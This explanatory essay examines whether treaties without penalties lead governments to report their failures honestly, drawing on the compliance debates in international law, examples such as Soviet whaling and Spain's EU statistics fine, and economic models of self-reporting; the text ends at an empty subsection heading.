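# Non-punitive treaty reporting: does removing penalties make governments disclose their failures honestly?

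## What is non-punitive treaty reporting, and what is it meant to achieve?

In non-punitive treaty reporting, governments report how well they are keeping a treaty and face no penalty under the treaty for what the reports reveal. It is meant to get governments to admit failures while there is still time to do something about them. Suppose a government has promised to cut an industrial pollutant by 30 per cent by 2030. In 2027 its environment ministry projects a cut of only 20 per cent, and the next national report is due in six months. Ministers can publish the projection, send the report late or never, or pick a method of calculation that brings the figure closer to 30 and hope that no outsider checks the calculation.

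If a treaty fines governments that miss their targets, they have a reason not to publish their failures. Several recent agreements therefore leave out fines. The High Seas Treaty protects marine life in waters beyond national control, and its implementation began on 17 January 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). It provides for a committee that must work in a "transparent, non-adversarial, and non-punitive manner", according to Harvard University's *Implementation and Compliance*. The World Health Organization's amended rules on disease outbreaks set up a committee of states in nearly the same words, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes, and the Paris Agreement on climate change uses the same vocabulary. Advocates point to experience with environmental treaties, which suggests that such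 committees work best when they avoid confrontation and encourage governments to come forward and ask for help, according to IDDRI (2025), a French policy institute.

### The report-and-review cycle

Reporting starts inside the country, where officials collect data. Much of what environmental treaties regulate is private activity, so governments depend on what companies tell them. *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Raustiala, 2001), a survey for the UN Environment Programme, found that industrial firms sometimes held the best figures, as with ozone-destroying chemicals. None of the ten treaties required firms to report directly.

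The government then sends a report to the treaty's permanent staff, called the secretariat. Reports are due every year under some treaties and every three years under others.

The next step is expert review, which varies a great deal between treaties. When Raustiala wrote, reviewers under the UN climate convention analysed the major industrialised countries' reports in detail, while the biodiversity convention's secretariat wrote general summaries without analysing individual reports. Fewer than half of the ten treaties had any process for reviewing what governments had done at home; under the others, the secretariat mostly collected and circulated the reports. Even a proper review can be shallow. Cage (2017), in *Will the Transparency Rulebook thwart free-riders in the Paris Agreement?*, pointed out that climate reviewers at the time could look at the raw data behind a developed country's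 report, but could see a developing country's data only if its government had supplied them.

Some treaties also let other governments question the country under review. C2ES (2025), a US climate policy institute, describes the climate version of this process. Governments submit written questions, and the country has several weeks to reply formally before attending a working session in person. The whole exchange takes about four months.

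The last step is the response, which most of the subject's terms describe. A facilitative response offers advice, discussion or help after a failure. For example, a committee might suggest a plan or direct the government to funding and technical assistance. A non-punitive treaty imposes no penalty for what a report reveals. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, lists the penalties states can face as payments, the loss of privileges under the treaty, and trade, military or economic sanctions. "Facilitative" and "non-punitive" are often used together, but they mean different things. A treaty can offer help while keeping a sanction in reserve, or it can have no sanctions and offer no help.

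Leniency is a different approach, in which a violator who confesses gets a reduced penalty or none, while those who stay silent still face the full penalty. Competition authorities use it against price-fixing cartels. It works only if there are penalties to reduce.

### Four things people call non-compliance

A government that sends no report has broken what Crossen calls a procedural obligation, as opposed to a substantive one such as controlling an activity. Procedural failures are common and easy to count. Raustiala found that reporting rates were often below 50 per cent. Small and poor governments complained that the reports took too much time and that the demands kept increasing. A missing report is hard to interpret because the ministry may be overworked or may be hiding a violation.

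The ministers who publish the 20 per cent projection are honestly reporting a shortfall, which is a gap between what a party promised and what it did or is on course to do. Shortfalls are a poor guide to effort. Raustiala notes that economic collapse in former communist countries produced perfect compliance with some environmental commitments, because factories closed and stopped polluting. A government can also miss a demanding target and still have changed its behaviour more than a neighbour that met an easy one. This is one of the better reasons not to punish shortfalls automatically.

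An error is an unintentionally wrong figure. Errors are a problem for any treaty because deliberate misreporting can look exactly the same. Cage describes how a government could shade its climate figures by choosing the data set or emission factor (the assumed pollution per unit of activity) that makes its record look best, or by ignoring unrecorded sources such as illegal coal mines. A statistician could make the same choices in good faith. More detailed reporting helps outsiders tell the two apart, but it adds to a burden that governments already complain about.

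A concealed breach is a deliberate violation that a party hides by silence or a false report. Soviet whaling is a clear example. The USSR signed the 1946 whaling convention but, from 1948, secretly caught whales illegally for about three decades. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Antarctic, they killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710.

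The promise of no punishment is meant for governments that honestly report a shortfall or make an honest error. It may also encourage a nervous ministry to submit a missing report, though it doesn't help one that lacks staff. It was not designed for deliberate misreporting, as in the Soviet case, but treaty wording seldom makes that distinction. Cage observes that the Paris Agreement provides no way to punish even a government that biases its figures on purpose, and concludes that the review process has to deter false reports by making them likely to be noticed.

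### The argument in four premises

Laid out in order, the case for non-punitive reporting runs as follows.

1. Governments know about their own failures earlier and in more detail than anyone else does.
2. They hide failures mainly because they fear penalties.
3. If a treaty removes the penalties, it removes the reason to hide.
4. Honest reports let others help, and let the parties correct the failure or the rule.

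So governments will report more of the truth under a treaty that does not punish them, and they will perform better as a result. Each of the four premises needs its own kind of evidence, but evidence for one is often cited as if it supported them all.

We can test premise 1 by comparing what governments reported with what others measured, or with what the governments' own archives later show. The whaling case supports the premise strongly. Much of what Ivashchenko and Clapham know comes from formerly secret Soviet industry reports, so the state had the true numbers all along. The premise is weaker where the activity is private and scattered, as the ozone data show, because a government cannot report what its companies have not told it.

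Premise 2 is about motive. The most direct evidence is a record of why officials kept quiet, but reporting rates under treaties with no penalties are also relevant. Of the ten treaties in Raustiala's survey, only the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had a formal procedure for reviewing compliance, yet low reporting rates were common across the group. Fear of a treaty penalty therefore probably explains little of the failure to report. It also does not explain well why the Soviet Union hid its whale catches. Ivashchenko and Clapham judge the Commission's inspection and enforcement inadequate, and they trace the catches to production targets that Soviet planners set without regard to how many whales there were. An honest report would have put those catches at risk even without a fine. A government that hides a failure so that it can carry on still has that motive when penalties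 are removed.

Testing Premise 3 requires comparing the same governments before and after a penalty is removed, or similar reporting systems with different penalties. The premise also depends on what counts as a penalty. Cage explains that under the Paris Agreement, publicity and pressure from other governments are supposed to replace the legal enforcement used elsewhere. But embarrassment strong enough to make a government try harder may also be strong enough to make it distort its figures. Honest disclosure can also have harmful consequences outside the treaty, such as a lawsuit or a travel ban.

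To test premise 4, researchers have to follow disclosed failures to see whether help arrived and performance improved. A high reporting rate is not evidence for the premise. Whaling does provide an example of the damage false reports can cause. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The Commission, believing that hunters were taking too many males, lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards the smaller females, which were already badly depleted. This is a good reason to want honest reports, but it doesn't show whether a promise of no punishment would have produced them.

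### Who pays: three designs

Writers often say that a system "does not punish disclosure". This can describe two quite different designs, both of which differ from a system that punishes every breach.

| Design | A government that reports its own breach | A government that hides its breach and is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is punished | No penalty | No penalty |
| Only those who conceal are punished | No penalty, or a reduced one | Full penalty |
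| Everyone in breach is punished | Full penalty | Full penalty |

If a treaty punishes every government in breach, admitting a breach brings a certain penalty and silence only a possible one, so a government that expects to escape detection does better to say nothing. Critics of sanctions are right about this. If the treaty punishes nobody, both honesty and lying become less risky. Governments have one less reason to hide a breach, but no new reason to disclose it unless the help on offer is worth having. If the treaty punishes only those who conceal a breach, which is the approach leniency programmes take, honest governments are treated differently from dishonest ones.

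A treaty body that punishes only concealment has a much harder job, because it has to find false reports and then tell lies from mistakes. The European Union's budget rules show what that involves. EU governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of national output, and they report their figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The rules allow fines for the deficit itself. A separate provision, *Sanctions concerning the manipulation of statistics*, part of a 2011 regulation, allows fines of up to 0.2 per cent of output for a government that misrepresents its figures "intentionally or by serious negligence". Investigators can make on-site inspections and examine the accounts of public bodies at every level of government. Few treaties give their reviewers that much access.

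Spain has been through both procedures. In March 2012 it sent Eurostat figures that left out health spending in the region of Valencia. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2015/1289* (2015) records that the later correction came to €1.893 billion and sets the starting point for the fine at 5 per cent of that, or €94.65 million. The Council of the European Union (2015) then announced a fine of €18.93 million, a fifth of the starting point and the first fine for data manipulation under the 2011 regulation. EUbusiness' *Spain, Portugal escape EU budget fines* (2016) reported that a year later the two countries faced fines of up to 0.2 per cent of output for failing to act on their deficits, but the member states waived them. In *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*, auf dem Brinke (2016) wrote that no country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

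EU rules allowed it to punish every government in breach, but up to the summer of 2016 it had fined a government only for a false report, never for the deficit. That resembles a system that punishes only concealment, with two differences. First, the finding against Spain was serious negligence by a regional audit office, with no finding of intent, so the offence fell somewhere between error and concealed breach. Second, Spain was fined even though, according to Courthouse News, it had corrected its figures immediately, after years in which auditors' warnings about Valencia went unheeded. A finance ministry that discovers an old mistake might therefore decide not to report it, which is what a leniency rule is meant to prevent.

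The choice of design also determines what evidence can support. If many cartel members confess under a leniency programme, that supports punishing only those who conceal, because the firms that kept quiet still faced the full fine. We can infer very little from it about a treaty in which nobody faces a penalty. Raustiala's recommendation fits the mixed design better than the pure one. The survey concludes that soft, non-confrontational review is important, but that the review systems that work contain disincentives as well as incentives.

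## Do treaties need penalties at all?

Raustiala wanted some disincentives alongside soft review. By then, scholars of international law and politics had been arguing for years about whether treaties need penalties. The managerial school holds that most treaty failures come from unclear rules, weak capacity or changed circumstances, and that governments can best manage them without sanctions. The enforcement school holds that a treaty demanding real sacrifice needs penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Neither school set out to explain disclosure, but a government that has failed by accident has much less to hide than one that has cheated, so the reasons governments fail also affect whether they will admit their failures.

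### The managerial case

The best-known statement of the managerial view is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties, and they admit that nobody can prove this. They find it plausible for two reasons. Officials do not have time to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of every obligation again, so they follow the existing rule. Governments also spend years negotiating treaties, so they have many chances to keep out terms they could not accept. On this view, deliberate violation is unusual, and most apparent violations have one of three other causes.

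One problem is ambiguous treaty wording. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the periphery of their territory. Some Soviet radars stood as much as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counted as the periphery.

Limited capacity can also keep states from complying with a treaty. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, it has to write regulations, enforce them and change what power companies and drivers do. Reporting takes capacity too. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual use of ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries, and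 a group of experts concluded that they lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the data.

The remaining cause is time. Treaties often require economic changes that take years, so a country that is still making them can look like a violator if its compliance is checked at a single moment.

Penalties do little about any of these problems, since a fine does not make a treaty's wording clearer or give a government trained statisticians. Chayes and Chayes also say that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and doubtful in effect, which makes them a poor tool in general and explains why governments rarely use them. They would rather settle disputes over what a treaty means, offer technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct visible to the others.

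Visibility matters because it lets other governments ask questions. When a state's conduct looks suspicious, they request an explanation, check it and ask again. This clears up honest misunderstandings, and a state that is cheating eventually has to comply or openly defy the treaty. Chayes and Chayes call this jawboning. One of their examples is a radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials maintained for years that it tracked objects in space and so was not covered by the ABM Treaty. They eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

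The Krasnoyarsk case combined persuasion with pressure, though. The United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so the Soviet Union faced consequences for its denials. Some observers also thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged Soviet planners to put this one even further inland. Threats appear elsewhere in the article. Japan joined a temporary whaling moratorium after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes allow for coercion in "egregious cases", so none of this contradicts them, but the successes they cite are weak evidence for doing without penalties altogether.

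They went further in a draft of their later book, *The New Sovereignty*, arguing that a state that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from a violation, which deters it "regardless of the prospect of sanctions". In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) quote this claim and dispute it. If the claim were true in general, a non-punitive treaty would need only good monitoring.

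Exposure removes the gain from cheating when that gain depends on secrecy. A government that inflates its figures to win praise loses the praise once everyone can see the real figures. But some governments keep what they gained after they are found out, as with the Soviet whaling fleets, which had already landed their catch. In such cases a lot depends on how other states respond. The treaty that limited warships between the two world wars is a discouraging precedent. Historical work cited by Downs and colleagues found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics held back its response to those it knew about or suspected.

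### The selection problem

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that penalties are rare, but they deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras choose what they play, and with less time to practise, hers may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

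Governments choose their treaties, which creates a selection problem. They seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect others to break. If they cannot or will not punish violations, they will mostly sign agreements that nobody is much tempted to violate. Compliance will then be high and penalties rare, but we will have learned nothing about how the same governments would behave under a treaty they were more tempted to break.

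To correct for this, we need to measure how demanding a treaty is. Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so researchers have to estimate it from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend. A promise to cut emissions by 30 per cent is deep if emissions would otherwise have stayed level, but it requires almost no change if factories were already closing, as they were in the former communist countries that Raustiala described.

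By this measure, several famous treaties look shallow. SALT II, the 1979 agreement on American and Soviet nuclear forces, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Economists cited by Downs and colleagues thought the Montreal Protocol mainly required cuts that CFC producers were already willing to make.

The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to dismiss. START cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent, and Downs and colleagues consider counting it among the deep treaties that needed little enforcement. But they point out that the Soviet political system had changed so much that its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. That is a fair point, but it shows a weakness in the measure of depth, which depends on this kind of guess. A critic could reclassify almost any awkward case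 by guessing differently.

Compliance figures can also mislead when violators supply them. Chayes and Chayes wrote in 1993 that members of the whaling convention had complied fully with its quotas, and that whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. But the Soviet fleets had left many of the whales they killed out of their reports, which is partly why the compliance record looked good.

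### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries to explain why a deeper treaty would need heavier penalties. Each country starts with a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods, the rate its government would choose without a treaty. Both would be better off if both cut their tariffs, but each would do better still if only the other did. A treaty commits them to equal cuts. If one side cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to 100 per cent.

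Call the size of the cut x. Let G(x) be what a government gains by cheating for one period, and B(x) what each side gains per period from keeping the treaty. The model assumes an interest rate of about 5 per cent, so a benefit next period is worth 0.95 of the same benefit now. A punishment lasting n periods is enough to prevent cheating when

G(x) ≤ B(x) × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The right-hand side is what the cheater loses during the punishment. For a two-period punishment, the bracket is about 1.85, which is enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent in the worked example. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but each added period helps less because losses far in the future count for little today. Even if the treaty collapses for ever, the bracket only reaches 19, which supports a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. If the cut were any deeper, a government would rather cheat once and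 lose the treaty for good.

There is a ceiling because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty. At 100 per cent, each government is at the rate that suits it best, so a small cut does it almost no harm, while the other side's cut is valuable from the first percentage point. A treaty with small cuts therefore benefits each government and leaves it little to gain by cheating. As the cuts deepen, each further point hurts a government more than the last. The equations in the article's appendix imply that the gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, so it is four times as large for a 10 per cent cut as for a 5 per cent cut, and sixteen times as large for a 20 per cent cut as for a 5 per cent cut. The benefits at first grow only roughly in proportion to the cut.

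The 37 per cent figure depends on the equations and the interest rate, and is not an estimate for any real treaty. A minister who cares mostly about the next election would discount the future more steeply, which would lower the ceiling. In other treaties too, asking for more requires a stronger deterrent. The deterrent also has to match what the cheater gains, which may be more than its victims lose, so making the cheater compensate them may not be enough.

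### Who notices a violation?

The model assumes that each government finds out when the other cheats. This is reasonable for tariffs, because exporters encounter them at the border, but less so for many other things that treaties regulate. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) argued that where treaty bodies get their information depends on whether the victims of a violation can easily tell who harmed them and whether their own government wants to protect them.

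| | Victims can easily tell who harmed them | Victims cannot easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| Their government protects them | Victims notice and their governments complain (trade) | The treaty body inspects (nuclear non-proliferation) |
| Their government does not protect them | Victims and campaign groups gather evidence (human rights) | Campaign groups do most of the monitoring (many environmental treaties) |

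A firm that loses sales to an illegal import quota notices quickly and can lobby its government to file a complaint. Governments also report on their own policies within the trade system, but according to Dai this has not been an effective way of uncovering violations. Secret nuclear work is harder to detect, and the states it threatens may notice nothing until there is a test. They have therefore given the International Atomic Energy Agency the money and authority to inspect nuclear sites itself, in addition to collecting reports from governments.

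Human rights treaties are the hardest test for self-reporting, since the government that writes the report may also have committed the abuse. Dai judges self-reporting to be less satisfactory in this field than in any other. A 1992 UN survey covered 164 states that had joined at least one of the main human rights conventions, and nearly all of them were behind on at least one report. The reports governments do submit can be evasive. The UN Human Rights Committee found Japan's first report, in 1980, vague and general. Before the second one, in 1987, twelve Japanese campaign groups obtained copies and published their own reports.

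The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, has done much better. Governments submitted over 80 per cent of the reports due in every year except during the Second World War. Worker and employer representatives sit with governments on its conference committee, and Dai argues that their presence discourages misrepresentation even before a report is written. The comparison is only suggestive, because a high submission rate does not show that the reports are honest, and governments may find labour standards less embarrassing to discuss than torture. Still, it suggests that ensuring somebody can contradict the reports could improve them without fines.

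### Replies and attempts to combine the schools

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a penalty. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that international lawyers tend to look for penalties written into the treaty. Political economists count any negative consequence a violator can expect, such as a withheld loan or a stalled negotiation on another subject. A treaty with no written penalties can therefore still be subject to substantial enforcement, and its record may partly reflect that enforcement.

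Rules for oil tankers show how the two approaches can work together. Early treaty rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance has been close to perfect, and the new rule did not depend on captains reporting their own discharges. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors can easily check for a tank, whereas nobody could monitor captains in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Both conditions look necessary, because the power to detain ships is little use against a discharge that nobody saw, and an inspector who finds a tank missing needs some way to respond.

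Downs and co-workers tested the link between depth and penalties more broadly by examining fifty environmental treaties that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. Strength of enforcement and depth were strongly correlated (0.74). But they measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since signing, a method Downs calls crude, and some of that change may have had nothing to do with the treaty. Governments keen to solve a problem may also be more willing to act and to accept penalties, in which case the penalties may not have caused the change.

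Managerial scholars can reply that treaty bodies almost never impose the penalties they have. Downs answers that a successful deterrent seldom has to be used, so we should expect penalties to be imposed rarely whether they work perfectly or don't matter at all. The cleanest test would compare the records of deep treaties with and without penalties. Too few deep treaties lack penalties to do this on any scale, though Downs points to ambitious, weakly enforced fishing agreements that went badly.

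A related group of scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, raise the objection most relevant to disclosure. They argue that penalties keep states from joining and create an adversarial atmosphere in which states stop sharing information. Downs compared fourteen treaties built on this group's advice, with broad membership and soft obligations, against seven that started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The stricter treaties achieved deeper cooperation at the median, and their membership grew by an average of 308 per cent. This is decent evidence, from a small sample, that penalties do not permanently deter states from joining. Downs did not examine whether governments reported more honestly, so the comparison does not test the claim about information.

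By 1998 a compromise was possible. Downs accepted that most treaties need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving is often the best way to handle failures. Chayes and Chayes had reserved coercion for the worst cases. Together, these positions suggest helping governments that fail through error or incapacity and penalizing deliberate breaches. But a cheating government has a strong incentive to present itself as confused or incapable. Downs adds that negotiators sometimes write vague clauses on purpose, and that a ministry's capacity is partly a political choice. If governments regularly receive money after failing to comply, others may also decide that compliance is less urgent. Dai's work is useful here because a treaty body needs independent information whether it plans to assist a government or punish it.

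### What each school expects as the stakes rise

On the managerial view, governments should keep reporting honestly under demanding treaties as long as they get help and others can check their reports. Harder obligations will produce more shortfalls, but most will be failures of capacity or timing that a government can safely admit. Chayes and Chayes expect states to tolerate shortfalls less as the stakes grow. They note that states have dealt severely with suspected breaches of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that members of the Montreal Protocol worked hard to obtain accurate reports once these became essential to the treaty. The managerial prediction for high-stakes treaties therefore already includes closer scrutiny and some pressure.

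The enforcement school wrote about compliance, but its reasoning extends easily to reports. As a treaty's requirements become more demanding, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and an honest report of a deliberate breach puts that gain at risk. Reports should therefore become less reliable as they become more important, unless detection and penalties increase too. Whether a particular violator would do better to confess also depends on its chance of being caught. Reports should be least reliable where a hidden breach could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, because the other parties might then be unable to punish the violator.

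The two schools expect much the same from shallow treaties, which demand little of governments. Governments have little to hide under these treaties and will probably report honestly with or without penalties, so their honest reports are poor evidence for either school. Testing one school against the other requires cases in which a government had something valuable to lose by telling the truth.

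## When does a violator gain by confessing?

A government with something to lose by telling the truth has to weigh the consequences of confessing against the likely consequences of staying silent. Economists have studied this choice for polluters, tax evaders and other offenders, and most of their work builds on the model in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In that model, a public authority can inspect and fine people and firms. Few treaty bodies have these powers, so the model's conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to governments.

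### The confession condition

Each person in the model can commit a harmful act that benefits them, and some would benefit more than others. An authority examines people at random. Let p be the chance that it detects a violator who keeps quiet, and s the penalty it then imposes. A violator who confesses pays a smaller penalty, r, and the authority does not examine them.

Staying silent costs nothing if the authority never looks and s if it does, which averages out at p × s. Kaplow and Shavell first assume that violators care only about this average. A violator then reports when

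r ≤ p × s

A violator with a 20 per cent chance of being detected and penalised 100 faces an expected penalty of 20 for staying silent. It will report itself only if the penalty for confessing is no more than 20. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) give a similar example in dollars in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. A violator with a 10 per cent chance of paying a $1,000 fine expects to lose $100, so a $99 fine for confessing is low enough to make reporting worthwhile.

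The discount should depend on how much the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suspect who confesses just after a crime, when the police have little evidence, should get a large reduction, while one who confesses after the police have built a strong case should get a small one. If the chance of detection in the first example rose to 90 per cent, a violator would confess even if the penalty for confessing were 90.

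### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

A lower penalty for confession need not encourage violations. People deciding whether to violate a rule consider the smaller of two expected penalties, r if they confess and p × s if they stay silent. If the authority sets r at exactly 20 in the example, both are 20. Anyone who would gain more than 20 from the violation commits it, and everyone else is deterred, just as they were before the authority reduced the penalty for confessing.

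The authority saves money because it does not have to examine people who have confessed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 factories discharge a banned chemical. Without confessions, the authority must examine 200 factories to cover a fifth of them. If all 300 violators confess, it examines a fifth of the remaining 700, or 140, and a factory that considers hiding a discharge still faces the same 20 per cent chance of detection.

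Confession also reduces risk. Many people would rather pay 20 for certain than face a one-in-five chance of paying 100, and some might pay somewhat more than 20 to avoid the gamble. The authority can set r a little above p × s and still receive reports from them.

Polinsky and Shavell add that early reports can limit the harm, for example by letting engineers contain a toxic leak sooner. This is probably the most important benefit for a treaty. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) summarises later models by the economist Robert Innes in which reporting limits harm because firms that report their own violations always clean up, whereas firms without that option clean up only after the authority catches them. In these models, self-reporting firms also spend less on avoiding detection.

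Self-reporting does not guarantee fewer violations. Deterrence stays the same only if the authority keeps p and s unchanged, and an authority that saves money on examinations may change how much it inspects. Rablen and Samuel find that compliance can rise or fall when a regulator introduces self-reporting, depending on how competitive the industry is and whether larger firms cost more to inspect.

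### When confession is too cheap

Suppose the authority cuts the confession penalty from 20 to 5. This doesn't make existing violators more honest, because they were all already willing to confess at 20. But people who would gain between 5 and 20 from a violation used to obey the rule, and now they violate it and confess. If confessing carries no penalty, anyone who would gain anything from a violation will commit it.

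This result assumes that violators who confess keep what they gained. A government that has to end a secret programme when it confesses also loses V, the value of the secret while it is kept, so penalty-free confession would appeal to it less.

Tax amnesties provide some evidence on the effect of reducing the penalties for confessing. Langenmayr (2014), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, studied a programme that the United States introduced in 2009 for people with undeclared money abroad, and found that it increased tax evasion. In Langenmayr's model, such programmes still raise more revenue after administrative costs, because the government collects from people it would otherwise have had to find. A finance ministry may accept that trade-off, but a treaty body does not collect back taxes, so it would need the benefits of correcting violations early to outweigh the harm from the additional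 violations.

The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), an article on the same research, advises governments to consider raising the fine for violators who confess when they expect detection to become more likely. Under the confession condition, if p rises from 20 to 30 per cent while r stays at 20, people planning a violation can still confess and pay only 20, so the additional inspections deter nobody.

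A violator might also confess to something minor to hide something serious. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version of the model with several offences. The penalty for confessing rises with the seriousness of the offence, up to a maximum, and anyone who lies faces the heaviest possible penalty. The authority most often examines people who claim a clean record, and it never examines those who admit the worst offence.

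Suppose the maximum penalty is 100, and the penalty after a confession is 20 for a serious offence and 5 for a minor one. To prevent serious offenders from gaining by concealment, the authority has to examine 20 per cent of the people who report no offence and about 16 per cent of those who admit a minor one. A serious offender who admits only a minor offence receives a penalty of 5 and has a 16 per cent chance of receiving another 95, so the expected penalty is about 20, the same as for an honest confession. The authority therefore has to examine people who report no offence more often than those who admit a minor one. Treaty reviewers do the opposite when they concentrate on countries that admit problems and accept reports of no problems without checking them.

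### Other costs of disclosure, and what help can do

Kaplow and Shavell leave out any costs of disclosure beyond the penalty, such as a lawsuit or a hostile parliament, but it is easy to extend their condition to illustrate the effect. If c stands for the other costs of confessing, a violator reports when

r + c ≤ p × s

With the same 20 per cent chance of detection and penalty of 100, a violator that stays silent can expect to lose 20 on average. If confessing brings other losses of 15, the treaty body can set a penalty of at most 5 for a confessed violation without making silence the better choice. If the other losses reach 25, silence is better even when confession earns a full pardon.

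Strictly, c should include only the extra harm a government suffers by coming forward. Inspectors may expose the violation and cause the same embarrassment anyway, but confessing makes it certain. If exposure does 10 units of harm and has a 20% chance of happening, a government that hides loses 2 units on average, so the extra harm from confessing is 8.

Now suppose the treaty punishes nobody, including governments that hide a breach. Then s is zero, which makes the right-hand side of the condition zero. Any other disadvantage of disclosure is enough to keep a calculating violator quiet. Better inspection does not help, because nothing happens to the violators that inspectors find. Removing the penalty for confessing encourages disclosure only if governments still stand to lose something by hiding a breach.

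Assistance can restore the incentive to confess. We can treat it as a negative r, because a government that confesses receives a benefit instead of a penalty. If the other costs of disclosure are 5 and the assistance is worth 10 to the government, it gains 5 by reporting, even if the treaty has no penalties. The table compares four designs, using an illustrative 20 per cent chance of detection and other costs of 5.

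| Design | Cost of confessing | Average cost of silence | A calculating violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 for every breach | 105 | 20 | Stays silent |
| Penalty of 100 only for concealment | 5 | 20 | Confesses |
| No penalties | 5 | 0 | Stays silent |
| No penalties, and help worth 10 for those who confess | −5 | 0 | Confesses |

The drawback of the help in the last row is that a government could gain by breaking the rule and then confessing, even if the breach itself brought it nothing. How serious this is depends on the kind of help. Cash would appeal to any violator, but training for statisticians, or equipment that replaces a banned chemical, is valuable mainly to a government that wants to comply. Practical assistance will therefore tend to draw confessions from governments that failed through lack of capacity more than from deliberate cheats.

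A treaty body could avoid rewarding breaches by offering the same help to every government that reports truthfully, even those with nothing to confess. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a note that rewards for truth-telling and for avoiding harm might improve their scheme, though they say this is contrary to actual practice. But a violator could falsely report compliance and collect the help too, so the treaty body has to be able to withdraw it from governments it catches lying, which amounts to a penalty for concealment. With a 20 per cent chance of detection and other costs of 5, the help would have to be worth at least 25, because a liar would lose it only one time in five.

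### What the model leaves out

Some officials will not lie to save money. *Lie aversion and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 2017) examines this possibility for ordinary law enforcement. If officials would accept a loss of 10 to avoid lying, they will report a breach whenever they would lose less than that by disclosing it, even with no penalty for silence. Non-punitive reporting is most likely to work with such officials, since removing the treaty penalty may reduce the loss from honesty to a level they will accept. Which figures governments are asked to report may also matter, because someone who would never enter a false figure might be comfortable leaving out one that nobody requested.

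Reputation can discourage confession or encourage it. A government that confesses may look incompetent or untrustworthy, which adds to c. If inspectors catch it lying, it may look much worse, and other governments may hesitate to sign anything else with it. Downs describes this kind of unwritten penalty, and it could lead calculating governments to report honestly even under a treaty with no formal penalties. Its effect depends on whether other governments would react and how likely inspectors are to find the lie.

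Reputation matters more when the parties expect to deal with each other for years, so a government has more to lose both by lying and by confessing. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the law often punishes repeat offenders more heavily, partly because past offences help predict future ones. A first confession can therefore bring closer scrutiny and a heavier penalty for any later breach, which gives a government that expects to breach again a reason not to confess.

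Officials may also have different incentives from the government they work for. The official who knows about a breach may risk a career by reporting it, while the treasury would pay any fine for hiding it. Polinsky and Shavell note that it may not matter whether a fine falls on a firm or its employee if the two can shift the burden between them by contract. A treaty body relies on the government to pass the treaty's incentives on to the right laboratory or regional office, which may be difficult if ministers do not know what that office is doing.

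Fear of liability can also stop organisations from looking for problems. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Arlen suggesting that companies may avoid monitoring their employees if finding and reporting a violation would make the company liable. A ministry could likewise decide not to audit a region whose figures look suspicious. A low penalty for confessing reduces this temptation but does not remove it if disclosure would seriously harm the ministry in other ways.

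#### Errors and uncertainty

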